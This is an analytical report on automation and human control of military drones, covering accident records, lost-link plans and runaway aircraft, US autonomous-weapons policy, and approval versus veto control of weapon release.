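Williams collected accident records for five types of uninhabited US military aircraft. The Army's records from 1989 to 2004 included 32 accidents involving the Hunter and 24 involving the Shadow, a smaller reconnaissance aircraft. The Navy listed 239 Pioneer mishaps from 1986 to 2002. The Air Force supplied only Class A mishaps, its most serious category, and listed 12 for the Predator and three for the Global Hawk from 1999 to 2003. Williams sorted the accidents by cause, using the reports, the opinions of safety staff and his own judgment, and he could assign several causes to one accident.

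The Shadow takes off from a launcher and lands under an automatic system, usually without help from its pilot. The pilot cannot see the landing, so an observer outside reports touchdown, and the pilot then orders the engine to stop.

| Aircraft | How it lands | Accidents | Involving human factors | Involving a landing error or landing-system failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter | External pilot, by eye | 32 | 15 (47%) | 7 pilot errors (22%) |
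| Pioneer | External pilot, by eye | 239 | 68 (28%) | 46 pilot errors (19%) |
| Predator | Pilot in control station, by camera | 12 | 8 (67%) | 1 pilot error (8%) |
| Shadow | Automatic system | 24 | 5 (21%) | 6 system failures (25%) |
| Global Hawk | Automatic, from a stored plan | 3 | 1 (33%) | None identified |

Human factors played a part in a much smaller share of accidents on the Shadow than on the Hunter. Automatic landing may explain the difference, because external pilots' errors in take-off and landing accounted for 10 of the Hunter's 15 human-factors accidents. But the Shadow's landing system failed in a quarter of its accidents, slightly more than the share of Hunter accidents that involved pilots' landing errors. Adding those failures to the Shadow's human-factors accidents gives at most 11 of 24, or 46%, almost exactly the share of Hunter accidents that involved human factors.

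These shares do not show which method is safer. If Shadows crashed half as often per landing as Hunters, and half as often from every other cause, the percentages would be the same. A fair comparison needs the number of landings, which Williams did not report.

A fair comparison of automatic and manual landing would also need similar aircraft doing similar work. Some Pioneers landed on ships by flying into a net, which is hard to compare with stopping on a runway. The Pioneer entered service 13 years before the Global Hawk first flew. A Global Hawk cost about $20 million, against $650,000 for a Pioneer and $325,000 for a Shadow. Cheap aircraft had wooden propellers and poor sealing against rain, and component failures figured in 65% of Pioneer accidents, regardless of how the crew controlled the aircraft. The services also selected and trained their operators differently. Any of these differences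 could hide the effect of automatic landing or produce a false one.

*Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006) later narrowed the flight-control problems to three: the external pilot's reversed controls, the transfer of an aircraft between control stations, and the automation of flight control itself. Automatic landing removes the problem of reversed controls but does not address transfers between stations.

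In one case, a Shadow's landing system failed and the crew commanded the damaged aircraft to stop its engine. The command never arrived because the aircraft's antenna was broken, and the control station's software kept it pending. When the same station took over a second Shadow on its approach, the software sent the pending command to that aircraft, which crashed too. The crew had skipped checklist steps, but their display also hadn't clearly shown that the command was still active.

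### Mishap rates

Rates per flight hour are more useful than shares of accidents. Tvaryanas and Thompson reported in 2008 that the Air Force had lost 14.2 Predators per 100,000 flight hours in the five years to fiscal 2005. The comparable rates were 3.0 for the U-2, a crewed spy plane, and 1.6 for the A-10, a crewed attack jet.

The Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk all had high mishap rates at first, which fell sharply as operators gained practice and the fleets flew more, according to Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* (2018). In fiscal 2017, the Reaper had four Class A mishaps in a record 292,000 hours, which gives

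*4 ÷ 292,000 × 100,000 ≈ 1.4 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours*.

That was an unusually good year. From fiscal 2015 to 2021, the service averaged 7.2 Class A mishaps and nearly 4.6 lost aircraft a year with the MQ-9 Reaper, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* (2025). If the fleet flew about as much each year as in 2017, those averages equal roughly 2.5 mishaps and 1.6 losses per 100,000 hours. The Reaper's loss rate would then be far below the Predator's early rate and close to the A-10's.

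The Global Hawk had one Class A mishap and one in the next category, Class B, between fiscal 2012 and the Air Force Times article, while its annual flying hours almost tripled. This is a good record for the most automated type in Williams's review, but one more crash would have doubled the Class A count, and the Global Hawk usually cruises above the weather and other traffic.

Outsiders cannot calculate a current mishap rate for the MQ-9 from the Air Force's public data, which in August 2025 still ended at fiscal 2021. By 5 August 2025, the Air Force Safety Center had logged three Class A mishaps that year for unmanned aircraft of all types. In 2025 the service as a whole had its fewest Class A mishaps in a decade, and its preliminary rate for 2026 was even lower, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine 'Concerning' Rise in Incidents* (2026).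 These service-wide figures include crewed aircraft, so they reveal little about the MQ-9. Comparisons over time also need care because the damage threshold for a Class A mishap rose from about $1 million in Williams's period to $2.5 million by 2025.

The Reaper became safer while crews were still flying it much as they would a crewed aircraft, which weakens the argument that safety depends on taking manual control away from the pilot. Much of the improvement seems to have come from practice. Some losses also have nothing to do with the control mode. The MQ-9 that lost its propeller over the Mediterranean had a ring in its propeller assembly that may have worn out before its scheduled replacement at about 1,500 flight hours.

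Human error became the main cause of Predator accidents as the equipment matured. Robert Nullmeyer, a research psychologist assisting the Air Force Research Laboratory, found that equipment problems were the main factor in accidents from 1997 to 2006, but that human error caused 83% of more recent ones, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He blamed gaps in skill and knowledge, overly narrow attention, and poor crew coordination. An automatic landing system would help with some of the skill problems but would do little to improve coordination.

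Nullmeyer's account of the earlier years fits poorly with Williams, who found human factors in eight of 12 Predator accidents between 1999 and 2003 and component failures in five. They may have counted different accidents, or differed on which problems to attribute to human error and which to bad equipment. On the Predator's keyboard, for example, the key sequence for the lights was almost the same as the one that cut off the engine. If a pilot confused the two and crashed, an investigator could reasonably blame the pilot or the designer.

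### The Global Hawk that taxied at 155 knots

In December 1999, a Global Hawk had trouble regulating the temperature of its electronics compartment and landed at an alternate airport stored in its mission plan. The crew then ordered it to taxi. Unknown to them, a bug in the planning software had set the plan's taxi speed for that point to 155 knots (287 km/h). The aircraft accelerated, could not make a turn and ran off the runway, collapsing its nose gear and suffering extensive damage.

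The aircraft followed its instructions, and no one mishandled the controls. The radius of a turn grows with the square of speed, so for the same sideways force an aircraft at 155 knots needs a turning radius 100 times as large as it would at 15.5 knots. A limit on taxi speed, in the planning software or aboard the aircraft, would presumably have prevented the accident.

The planning process gave people plenty of time to find the error. According to the accident report, planning could begin up to 270 days before a flight, and planners became actively involved 90 days before. Once the Air Force had settled the targets, the planners took three to five weeks to write and validate the plan, including 10 days for validation. But the work involved people from many organisations, and a taxi speed at an alternate airport was easy to overlook in a plan that covered every part of the flight.

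The crew were in the loop by the definition in the first section, because they approved the taxi, but they did so without seeing the speed that made it dangerous. Williams recommended showing crews the intended taxi speed before they give such a command. The aircraft's status reports did little to help crews catch faults, because they showed no trends and were in hexadecimal, a base-16 notation that programmers use. Tvaryanas also thought that operators did not monitor the planning software closely, and that this left them less aware of the situation and less able to deal with a fault.

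Bad sensor data can have a similar effect, as it did in the crash of a Fire Scout, an uninhabited Navy helicopter, in November 2000. Ground handling had damaged the aircraft's antennas, and its radar altimeter read two feet while it was hovering at 500. When it was ordered to land, it descended two feet. The control system registered a landing and, as designed, shut down the engine at 498 feet.

In both cases, automation had removed the chance that a pilot would mishandle the stick, but it relied on work others had done earlier. Its safety therefore depends partly on how well planners, programmers and ground crew check that work, and on whether the aircraft checks that an instruction or reading is plausible before acting on it.

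### Take-off and landing on newer aircraft

Public accident data for the MQ-9 Reaper end in fiscal 2021, so outsiders cannot properly compare its accident rate before and after the Air Force moved to automatic take-off and landing by satellite.

Neither of the two CCA designs began with a tradition of pilots flying from a cockpit. General Atomics and Anduril both began flight tests in the second half of 2025, but they introduced steps such as fully automated take-off and landing in a somewhat different order, according to FlightGlobal (2026). Because the two prototypes therefore reached major milestones at different times, an early lead on one milestone is weak evidence that either design has better automation.

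On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff from an airport owned by General Atomics in the California desert. Nobody was hurt. The company paused flight tests the same day, according to its *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026). Six weeks later, it announced that the aircraft was a total loss and that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The Air Force and the company reviewed the accident together, and technical authorities endorsed software changes before flights resumed, according to the company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026).

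An autopilot needs both figures to fly well. A heavier aircraft needs more speed or a higher nose angle to produce enough lift. The centre of gravity affects how strongly the nose rises or falls for a given movement of the controls, so an autopilot with the wrong figure may correct too much or too little. Just after take-off, the aircraft also has very little height in which to recover. The announcement did not explain how the miscalculation arose, so it is unclear whether the fault was in the formula or its input data.

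The published cause of the crash concerns the basic autopilot, not how mission software interprets a tactical order, so the crash is not evidence against tactical autonomy. It does suggest that designers should not assume the lower layers are reliable just because autopilots are old technology. A new airframe has different weights, balance and responses, which the autopilot must handle correctly.

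### A rule for dividing the work

A sensible rule is to automate whatever needs correcting faster than the link and the operator allow, and to keep people for tasks with high uncertainty. The timing works as it does for a veto. With *A* seconds before damage becomes unavoidable, a round trip of *T* over the link and an operator's response time of *t*, automation is necessary if

*A < T + t*.

In collision avoidance, for example, two aircraft closing at 500 metres per second get 6 km closer during a two-second delay and a 10-second human response. At the National Academies workshop, Marcie Langelier of the US Navy said that collision avoidance on the MQ-4C Triton, a naval patrol aircraft, had to be automatic and aboard the aircraft because of closing speeds and delays. She wanted the operator to learn about any avoiding manoeuvre as soon as possible after it happened. Designers also had to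 decide when a pilot could override the system and how the system would take back control afterwards.

The inequality identifies only the tasks that must be automated. Designers may automate slower tasks as well, because people get worse at repetitive work over time. However, crews who rarely land by hand may not be much use as a backup.

The other half of the rule draws on Mary Cummings's argument, in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), that people must be in the loop where uncertainty is likely. She arranged tasks on a scale from skills through rules and knowledge to expertise. A skill such as keeping wings level is fairly easy to automate with good sensors. Tasks get harder to automate as they depend more on judgment, and the hardest are those where expertise has to deal with high uncertainty.

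Cummings's main evidence was that machine perception is brittle, meaning that it can work well and then fail badly after a small change. A few pieces of tape on a stop sign could make a computer-vision system classify it as a speed-limit sign, and changing a single pixel could alter what a system recognised in an image. An enemy has good reason to look for such weaknesses. Hughes raised the same concern when he asked how robust automation would be to intentional disruption.

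Cummings reported a limited experiment in which supervisory control helped under normal conditions but could slow the response when uncertainty grew, as in a simulated accident. Even then, it did no worse than manual control. The experiment did not show that people handle uncertainty well from a control station. It supports giving operators better help with unexpected events, but not returning them to manual control.

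The brittleness argument also applies to some modes more than others. An autopilot holding altitude relies on pressure readings and motion sensors, and does not need to recognise objects. Perception matters much more when tactical software has to identify an aircraft or decide what is happening on the ground. Cummings's examples date from 2018 or earlier, and image recognition has changed greatly since then, so they do not establish how often current mission software would make similar mistakes. The test flights so far do not settle this either, because following a pilot's directives on a planned flight is a different task from recognising something unfamiliar that an opponent has tried to disguise.

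Flying a stable climb belongs at the skills end of Cummings's scale, yet in the more recent YFQ-42A crash the automation failed at it because it had the wrong weight and balance data. The Fire Scout had failed in much the same way because it had a false height. Both cases support her condition about good sensors and extend it to the other data that an autopilot uses. Simple tasks are suitable for automation only if the aircraft has reliable information about its own state or can detect when that information is wrong.

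Dividing tasks into smaller parts makes the rule easier to apply. During a landing, for example, the aircraft has to correct for gusts within a second or so, which calls for automation when the control link is long. The decision whether to land, or to divert because the runway may be damaged, can often wait for a person.

Some events are too fast for the operator and too unusual for the software. Bill Kaliardos of the Federal Aviation Administration told the workshop that full automation was probably not feasible in the foreseeable future, because people lack the experience to automate responses to circumstances that are "unknown and unknowable". An operator on a slow link may not have time to help either. Designers can sometimes provide that time by having the aircraft fly higher. A wrongly set fuel switch stopped the engine of an Altair, a relative of the Reaper, during a transfer between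 control stations, but the aircraft was high enough for the crew to restart it. The YFQ-42A had no such margin, and the main protection for people on the ground was that it was not flying over anyone.

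## What the aircraft should do when the link fails

An aircraft is in a lost link state when it can no longer exchange data with its operator. A human on the loop can then no longer monitor it or intervene, and a weapon that needs human approval to fire can only hold fire. Flight has no equivalent default, because the aircraft must keep moving and burning fuel, so someone has to decide before take-off what it will do if the link fails.

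*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes prior control, which people exercise before a problem arises, from realtime control, which they exercise while it is happening. A plan for a lost link is a form of prior control. Prior control leaves more time to think but relies on older information, so the paper recommends making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and using realtime control for late adjustments. The crew can't make late adjustments once the link is lost, so they have to keep the plan up to date while they can still reach the aircraft.

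### How often links fail, and how anyone can tell

Suppose a link drops on average once in 50 flight hours, and each loss is independent of the others. The chance of at least one loss in a sortie of *t* hours is

*P = 1 − e^(−t/50)*.

If a link fails at random, on average once every 50 hours, the chance of at least one failure is 18% on a ten-hour sortie and 62% on a 48-hour flight like the MQ-9B's in 2017. A squadron flying one ten-hour sortie a day would, on average, lose a link on more than one sortie a week. About one ten-hour sortie in 57 would have two or more failures, so the plan also has to cover a link that comes back and fails again. The 50-hour figure is only an illustration, and the real rate depends on the equipment, the terrain and the opponent.

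Many link losses are brief. Roos, Reuber and Roessingh (2014), in *Human Factors Implications of RPA Flight in Non-Segregated Airspace*, worked through typical flights with military pilots to find where human error could occur. They traced lost links to the aircraft's manoeuvres, accidental operator inputs, and faults in the aircraft, the connection or the control station. The equipment often restores contact by itself, and the crew may not notice a short gap. But the gap can trigger an automatic change of flight mode, leaving the crew mistaken about what the aircraft is doing. Roos and colleagues suggested a clear visual or audible signal of the mode.

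The aircraft needs a timer to tell a brief gap in the link from a real loss. If the timer is too short, the aircraft abandons its task over a few seconds of interference. If it is too long, the aircraft flies on with nobody in control, covering about 6 km a minute at 200 knots.

A partial link failure can be worse than a complete one. In August 2021, the workstation controlling a Global Hawk froze 14 hours into a flight. The aircraft had a stored plan for returning to base, but the pilot did not cut the remaining connection, and the aircraft arrived too high. It tried to go around for another approach, missed the runway and crashed north of the base in North Dakota. According to the accident report quoted by Marchbank, it would have descended normally if the pilot had cut the link.

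The right response also depends on whether the aircraft is in the air or on the ground, because a procedure written for flight can be wrong just after landing. In September 2020 an MQ-9 was rolling along a runway in Kuwait after landing when another unit tried to launch a second MQ-9 on the same frequency. The first aircraft lost its uplink and swerved left, and its built-in lost-link procedure began to act on the engine while it was still on the ground, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION REPORT RELEASED* (2021). The aircraft left the runway and suffered catastrophic damage.

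### Five things it could do

An aircraft that has lost its link can climb and try to reconnect, loiter, return, continue its mission or end the flight. Most plans combine several of these in sequence.

Climbing helps a direct radio link because the Earth's curvature blocks the signal at long range. The distance to the radio horizon is roughly

*d ≈ 4.1 √h*,

with *d* in kilometres and the aircraft's height *h* in metres. Climbing from 3,000 to 6,000 metres extends it from about 225 to 320 km. Height does much less for a satellite link, which already looks upward. In peacetime, an unannounced climb may take the aircraft through altitudes that controllers have given to others. In combat, it may expose the aircraft to more radars.

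Loitering gives the crew time to fix the fault or move to another control station, and it keeps the aircraft in one place that controllers can clear of traffic. How long it can last depends on fuel. With *E* hours of fuel left, a flight home of *H* hours and a reserve of *R* hours, the limit is

*L = E − H − R*.

An aircraft that has seven hours of fuel, is two hours from home and keeps one hour in reserve can wait up to four hours for the link to return. In combat, an aircraft flying repeated circles is easy to target. If an enemy is jamming the area, the aircraft may also be waiting where the link cannot recover.

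Returning to base is the natural choice in peacetime. The worst outcome of a lost link is then a collision, and Roos and colleagues pointed out that the crew can still call air traffic control and ask for more separation around the aircraft. Controllers can provide this best if they know the route. Returning is harder to justify in combat, because it abandons the mission and may bring a damaged or misidentified aircraft towards friendly air defences.

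Continuing the mission can be safe in peacetime if the aircraft is following a route that controllers already have, because it then does what they expect. It may be unwise if the route goes far from any runway. In war, continuing stops an enemy from ending a mission by breaking the link. A reconnaissance aircraft can record its pictures and return with them. Continuing is riskier for an armed aircraft, because friendly troops may have moved or a ceasefire may have begun since the link failed.

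Ending the flight means bringing the aircraft down on purpose in a place where it should hurt nobody. This guarantees the loss of the aircraft, so it makes sense only when the alternative is worse, such as running out of fuel over a town or crossing a border. Commanders may also end a flight to keep a secret design out of enemy hands. But the aircraft may crash in the wrong place if its navigation is unreliable.

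### An example plan

The following plan is for a hypothetical armed aircraft that flies at 200 knots and is controlled over a satellite link. It crosses civil airspace to reach a patrol area near a neutral country's border. The times and distances are illustrative, and the order of the checks matters more than the exact values.

| Situation | What the aircraft does | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| No contact for up to 60 seconds | Keeps to its present leg, unless it is within 30 km of the border and heading towards it, in which case it turns away at once | No release |
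| No contact for over 60 seconds, in civil airspace | Signals lost link by transponder and follows the route that controllers hold, then lands | Safe |
| No contact for over 60 seconds, in the patrol area | Flies to a holding point away from the border, climbing only within airspace reserved for it | Cancels any approval not yet used |
| At the holding point | Circles for 30 minutes, or less if fuel requires, then returns by a stored route | Safe |
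| Commands fail but pictures still arrive, or the reverse | Treats this as a complete loss once 60 seconds have passed | Safe |
| On the runway | Idles the engine, brakes and stays on the ground | Safe |
| Link returns | Carries on with the current step until the operator has checked its position and mode and takes over | Needs a new approval |
| Cannot reach any planned runway | Flies to an uninhabited point and ends the flight there | Safe |

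The border rule overrides the timer because an aircraft 30 km from the border reaches it in less than five minutes. Waiting a minute would use up a fifth of that time, while an unnecessary turn does very little harm. The rule for a returning link deals with the mode confusion that Roos and colleagues described. If the aircraft resumed its old task as soon as it received a signal, it could change course just as the crew were working out what it had been doing.

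Cancelling unused approvals is the most debatable entry. An operator may have approved an attack on a particular vehicle ten seconds before the link failed, and the aircraft could still carry it out as ordered. The argument for cancelling is that the approval relied on information that nobody can now update. A commander in a major war might instead let approvals remain valid for a short, fixed time and at a fixed place, because otherwise a brief interruption could prevent the attack.

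For combat, planners might also move the holding point behind friendly lines, remove the climb from the plan and let an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft finish its route. They would probably change the border rule least, because an armed aircraft that strays into a neutral country can cause a crisis at any point in the war.

On a ten-hour flight, the crew have to update the aircraft's plan for losing the link, because a route home that was safe at take-off may run through a storm or another unit's firing area by the evening. They need the link to send these updates. Air Force Times' *Air Force investigation finds Reaper crashed after signal lost* (2018) describes a pilot who tried to send new emergency instructions to a Reaper returning from a mission, but also powered down a modem that connected it to the crew. A second Reaper, on the ground, was transmitting at high power and interfered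 with the signal. The crew lost the aircraft's status reports and their awareness of the situation, and the signal problems disrupted the update. An aircraft should therefore confirm which plan it holds, and crews should finish their updates before switching equipment or frequencies.

### When the plan does not work

According to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, an armed MQ-9 on a combat mission over Afghanistan stopped responding to its operators on 13 September 2009 and continued on a course that would have taken it out of the country. A crewed US aircraft brought it down in a remote northern area, where the MQ-9 hit a mountainside without injuring civilians.

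Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) gives more dramatic details, summarising a New York Times account of leaked Pentagon files published by WikiLeaks. According to the Times, operators repeatedly failed to regain control as the Reaper headed for Tajikistan. The Times also reported that an F-15E fighter destroyed the Reaper's engine with a Sidewinder missile, and that the operator, who had regained control at the last minute, steered the aircraft into the mountain. Neither account explains the central failure, that the aircraft held its course instead of turning back.

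The failure of a Navy Fire Scout helicopter is better understood. On 2 August 2010, operators at Patuxent River in Maryland lost contact with it about 75 minutes after take-off. It should have returned to base, but it flew northwest into the restricted airspace around Washington until the operators switched to another control station and recovered it. According to FlightGlobal (2010), the Navy found a "software anomaly" that had let the aircraft depart from its stored procedures, and it restricted flights while it prepared a fix. No crewed aircraft came into conflict with the helicopter, according to Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace*.

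Several details differ between reports. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that an "unfortunate user action" contributed, whereas the Navy statement quoted by FlightGlobal gives the software as the only cause. Flying describes the stored procedure as a landing, not a return to base. FlightGlobal gives the distance as 32 km or 20 nautical miles, but the 32 km is probably a conversion error, because 20 nautical miles is 37 km, the same as the 23 miles in the other two reports. If CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* is right, the helicopter came no closer than about 40 miles to the capital.

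The Fire Scout case is the clearest warning for designers because the lost-link plan was reasonable but the software that should have started it was faulty. Operators may never discover such a fault on flights where the link works. The Navy had flown the type for more than 1,000 hours since December 2006, but flying with a working link gives little evidence about what the aircraft will do when the link fails, so engineers have to break the link deliberately in trials.

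Much less is certain about the Russian S-70 Okhotnik, a stealthy, fighter-sized uninhabited jet that came down near Kostyantynivka in eastern Ukraine on 5 October 2024. A local Ukrainian official first claimed that Ukrainian forces had shot down a Russian bomber, according to ABC News' *Ukraine downs a Russian warplane and Russia claims gains in the east*. Video and wreckage soon suggested that a Russian aircraft had shot down the Okhotnik flying with it. Many reports identified the shooter as an Su-57 fighter, but Janes, the defence publisher, could not confirm the type from the footage.

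The Russians' reason for firing is also unconfirmed. According to Janes, unnamed Russian defence officials told Russian media that the S-70 had malfunctioned on a test flight and that its escort destroyed it for safety. Analysts cited in BBC News' *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* thought the Russians had probably lost control of it, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming, and then shot it down to keep Ukraine from getting it. Neither government had commented officially at that point. The two explanations are compatible, since a malfunction can cause a loss of control, but only the analysts' explanation involves Ukraine. The reported remains of a glide bomb in the wreckage suggest that the flight was more than an ordinary test.

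If the S-70 was shot down to protect its secrets, the shot came too late, because the wreck landed on Ukrainian-held ground. A plan to end the flight would have had to take effect before the aircraft crossed the front line. If that plan were automatic, an enemy who could trigger it could destroy a valuable aircraft without firing.

Some aircraft disappear after losing their link. A Predator lost its return link on a mission in May 2009 and never came back to base, and investigators presumed that it had crashed, according to Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009). Another Predator lost its link in September 2017, and its crew could not restore it. A U.S. Air Force investigator attributed the loss of the aircraft to the link failure, whose cause was unknown, and searchers had not found the wreckage when the inquiry ended. Without the wreckage, nobody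 can tell whether the aircraft failed to follow its lost-link plan or followed it until something else went wrong.

In the 2009 Reaper case and the S-70 case, a crewed aircraft stopped the runaway drone, and the Fire Scout's operators needed a second control station. A lost-link plan should therefore include a backup that does not depend on the same radio or software. Keeping a fighter ready for every patrol would be expensive, but a second station and an independent way to end the flight may be affordable for a large armed aircraft.

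### What jamming changes

The 18% estimate applies to accidental link losses, the usual kind in peacetime. In war, an opponent can choose when and where to break the link, so losses cluster where the mission matters most. If jamming raised the rate to one loss every two hours over the front, an aircraft on a five-hour patrol there would have a 92% chance of losing its link at least once. If it went home each time, the enemy could defeat it with little effort.

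Van Diggelen and colleagues list three reasons why armed forces want machines that can act without direct control: interference with radio signals, the speed of some engagements, and the number of machines. Jamming affects the lost-link plan most directly, because it gives commanders a reason to replace "return" with "continue" and, for armed aircraft, to ask how much of an attack can go ahead without contact.

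Some small attack drones in Ukraine can continue to a target without the radio link, but only for the last part of the flight. The operator chooses the target in the video feed, and software then tracks it and steers the drone. The link is often weakest at this stage, because the drone is low and may be close to the target's own jammers.

When the link fails, the operator still loses the ability to call off the attack, which they had before the drone locked on. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, which leaves little time for the scene to change, though a civilian could still step into it. The software could also lose the chosen vehicle behind smoke and lock on to a similar one nearby. The drone would then strike something that nobody had selected, even though a person had approved the attack.

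How much a person's choice governs the result depends on how exactly that person described the target. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare a guided torpedo, which carries out a decision people made at launch, with a mine set to explode at the sound of a certain kind of ship, and with an uninhabited boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. They see no sharp boundary between these cases. A drone that follows one marked vehicle for a few seconds is close to the torpedo. A drone ordered to find any tank in an area would be closer to the boat, and jamming alone would not turn the first drone into the second.

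Reported success rates for terminal guidance depend on which drones the source counts. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 40 get close enough to lock on, and 30 hit. A developer counting only those 40 could truthfully claim a 75% success rate, while the unit could truthfully report 30% of all launches. Before crediting the software with an improvement, a buyer would also want to know how drones without it did against similar targets and jamming, and who did the counting.

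Fibre-optic control instead keeps the person connected. As it flies, the drone unrolls a thin glass cable that carries pictures and commands as light, so radio jamming does not affect them. The operator can see the target until impact and turn the drone away at the last moment, so they can still approve or veto the attack. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break, so even this drone needs a plan for losing contact. A cable would also not suit a jet that manoeuvres over hundreds of kilometres.

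### US policy on attacks after contact is lost

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, once had an explicit rule for link failure. The 2012 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, required designers to ensure that semi-autonomous weapons on uninhabited aircraft and other uninhabited platforms would not respond to "degraded or lost communications" by selecting and engaging any target that an authorised human operator had not already selected. An administrative revision in 2017 kept the rule.

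The rule allowed a weapon to continue towards a target that a person had chosen before the link failed, but not to look for a new one. A weapon that fell outside these terms could still go to three senior officials for approval before development and again before fielding.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced that directive in January 2023 and left out the sentence about lost communications, but other provisions preserve much of its effect. The 2023 text defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, and it expressly includes weapons with terminal guidance if the operator keeps control of the selection. A weapon designed to choose new targets after losing contact would therefore count as autonomous, at least in that mode. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, explains in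 *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) that the new wording requires a review of any weapon with an autonomous mode. Both versions exempt some defensive and non-lethal uses from that review, and the 2023 text exempts more defensive uses.

| Question | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Does it have a separate rule for lost communications? | Yes, for semi-autonomous weapons on uninhabited platforms | No |
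| May a weapon continue to a target that an operator selected earlier? | Yes | Yes, under the definition of semi-autonomous |
| May a weapon select new targets after losing contact? | Not without senior approval, which some defensive and non-lethal uses do not need | The same, but more defensive uses are exempt |
| How does it treat communications trouble? | As a condition that designers must plan for | As one possible cause of failure, whose risks designers must minimise |

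The change matters most for faults. Under the 2012 rule, an engineer could cut the link in a trial and check whether the weapon ever chose a target by itself. If it did, even by mistake, the design broke the rule. The 2023 definition depends on what the designers intended, so the same mistake would count as a system failure. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive still lists communications degradation and jamming as possible causes of failure. The Department requires designers to reduce the risk of unintended attacks from such failures to an acceptable level, but adds that this does not mean never engaging targets.

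Another provision has a stronger effect when contact is lost. Both versions require a weapon to stop or get further instructions from the operator if it cannot complete an engagement within the time its commander intended, and in 2023 the Department added limits on the geographic area. A weapon with no link cannot get instructions, so it has to stop if it cannot meet these limits. This restricts an attack already under way but does not restore the old rule, because a weapon could still select a new target inside the permitted area and finish within the permitted time.

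The exemptions also leave unclear whether a weapon that keeps firing after its link breaks needs senior review. Under the 2023 text, an operator-supervised weapon can defend an uninhabited aircraft by attacking equipment, such as an incoming missile, without that review. The directive defines such a weapon as one whose operator can step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon system has failed. The Department counts communications degradation as a possible cause of failure, so the definition most naturally excludes a weapon that keeps firing without its link. But the directive does not say this explicitly, and a designer could argue that supervision is required only in normal operation. A sentence like the one from 2012 would have settled the point.

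## Approval or veto for the release of weapons

When the link works, commanders still have to choose between approval and veto control for each kind of attack. The choice matters most when the operator is too busy or slow to answer, because the weapon then holds fire under approval control but fires under veto control. Some critics doubt that either does much good if the operator accepts whatever the machine proposes.

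### The case for approval

A person can take account of information that the software lacks. Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, gives the example in *We Shot the Wrong People* of a child crouched beside a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that software compares an image with patterns it has learned, whereas a soldier also infers intent from behaviour and context. *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, describes a more routine case involving the Tactical Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. If an intelligence agency expects another target to appear soon, the operator has a reason to keep a missile back, but programmers generally cannot build such reports into the algorithm that ranks the missiles.

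In most attacks, approval control also does less harm than veto control when the operator fails to respond in time. The unfired missile is usually still available a minute later, whereas nobody can recall a missile released for lack of a veto. If every aircraft in a fleet carries the same faulty classifier, they may all propose the same kind of wrong attack, but under approval control each attack goes ahead only if a person mistakenly approves it.

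Approval makes it clear who took the decision. In August 2009, Ramos authorised his men to fire on what he believed was an enemy position, and two Rangers were wounded. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. Under veto control, an attack can go ahead even if the operator never saw the proposal, and the operator could then hardly claim to have taken the decision or to be responsible for it.

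His story also shows the limits of approval. Reports from his snipers and machine-gun team agreed with intercepted enemy radio traffic, so he had little reason to refuse. He thinks software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, which is an argument for machines that advise a human who decides. He limits his case to close combat on the ground, and accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace. Jets such as the CCA would probably do much of their fighting in those settings, so his argument supports approval more strongly for a strike on a city street than for an air-to-air shot.

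### The case for veto

If a weapon can't be released until the operator approves, a missing answer is safe only when the delay does no serious harm. For example, an uninhabited jet escorting a crewed tanker may detect a missile flying towards the tanker. If the jet needs approval to shoot the missile down and the answer comes late, the tanker's crew may die even though the jet could have saved them. The pilot responsible for answering may be dodging another missile at the time. Requests for approval are most likely to pile up when the operator has the least attention to spare.

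*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, by Cummings and colleagues, notes that approval adds a task for every action, which can overload an operator who supervises several aircraft. It cites experiments in which performance under approval control fell sharply as workload rose, and a 2006 study by Cummings and Mitchell in which veto control improved operators' performance at scheduling and carrying out tasks for several aircraft.

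*The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences* (Reynolds, 2009) cites earlier research in which airline pilots generally preferred approval control, but switched to veto control when the workload was high, the task was complex or time was short. Their preferences aren't evidence of better performance, but these pilots had long experience of working with automation.

Cummings and colleagues accepted veto control for shutting down a nuclear reactor that is close to a dangerous state, but thought it could be dangerous in military command. One reason is that a needless missile launch may kill someone, whereas a needless reactor shutdown loses electricity and money. Another is that military operators, unlike reactor operators, face enemies who may try to deceive them. The case for veto control is therefore strongest in defence against incoming weapons, where waiting is nearly as irreversible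 as firing and the target is unlikely to have people aboard.

Veto control may also be harder for the operator than it looks, because it saves effort mainly on the proposals that the operator doesn't check. Olson and Wuennenberg's *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft* considers an aircraft that starts a collision-avoidance manoeuvre by itself and lets the operator intervene afterwards. The operator no longer has to approve the manoeuvre, but has to recognise what the aircraft is doing, work out why, and find a way to stop it if necessary.

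### What happens to the proposals nobody checks

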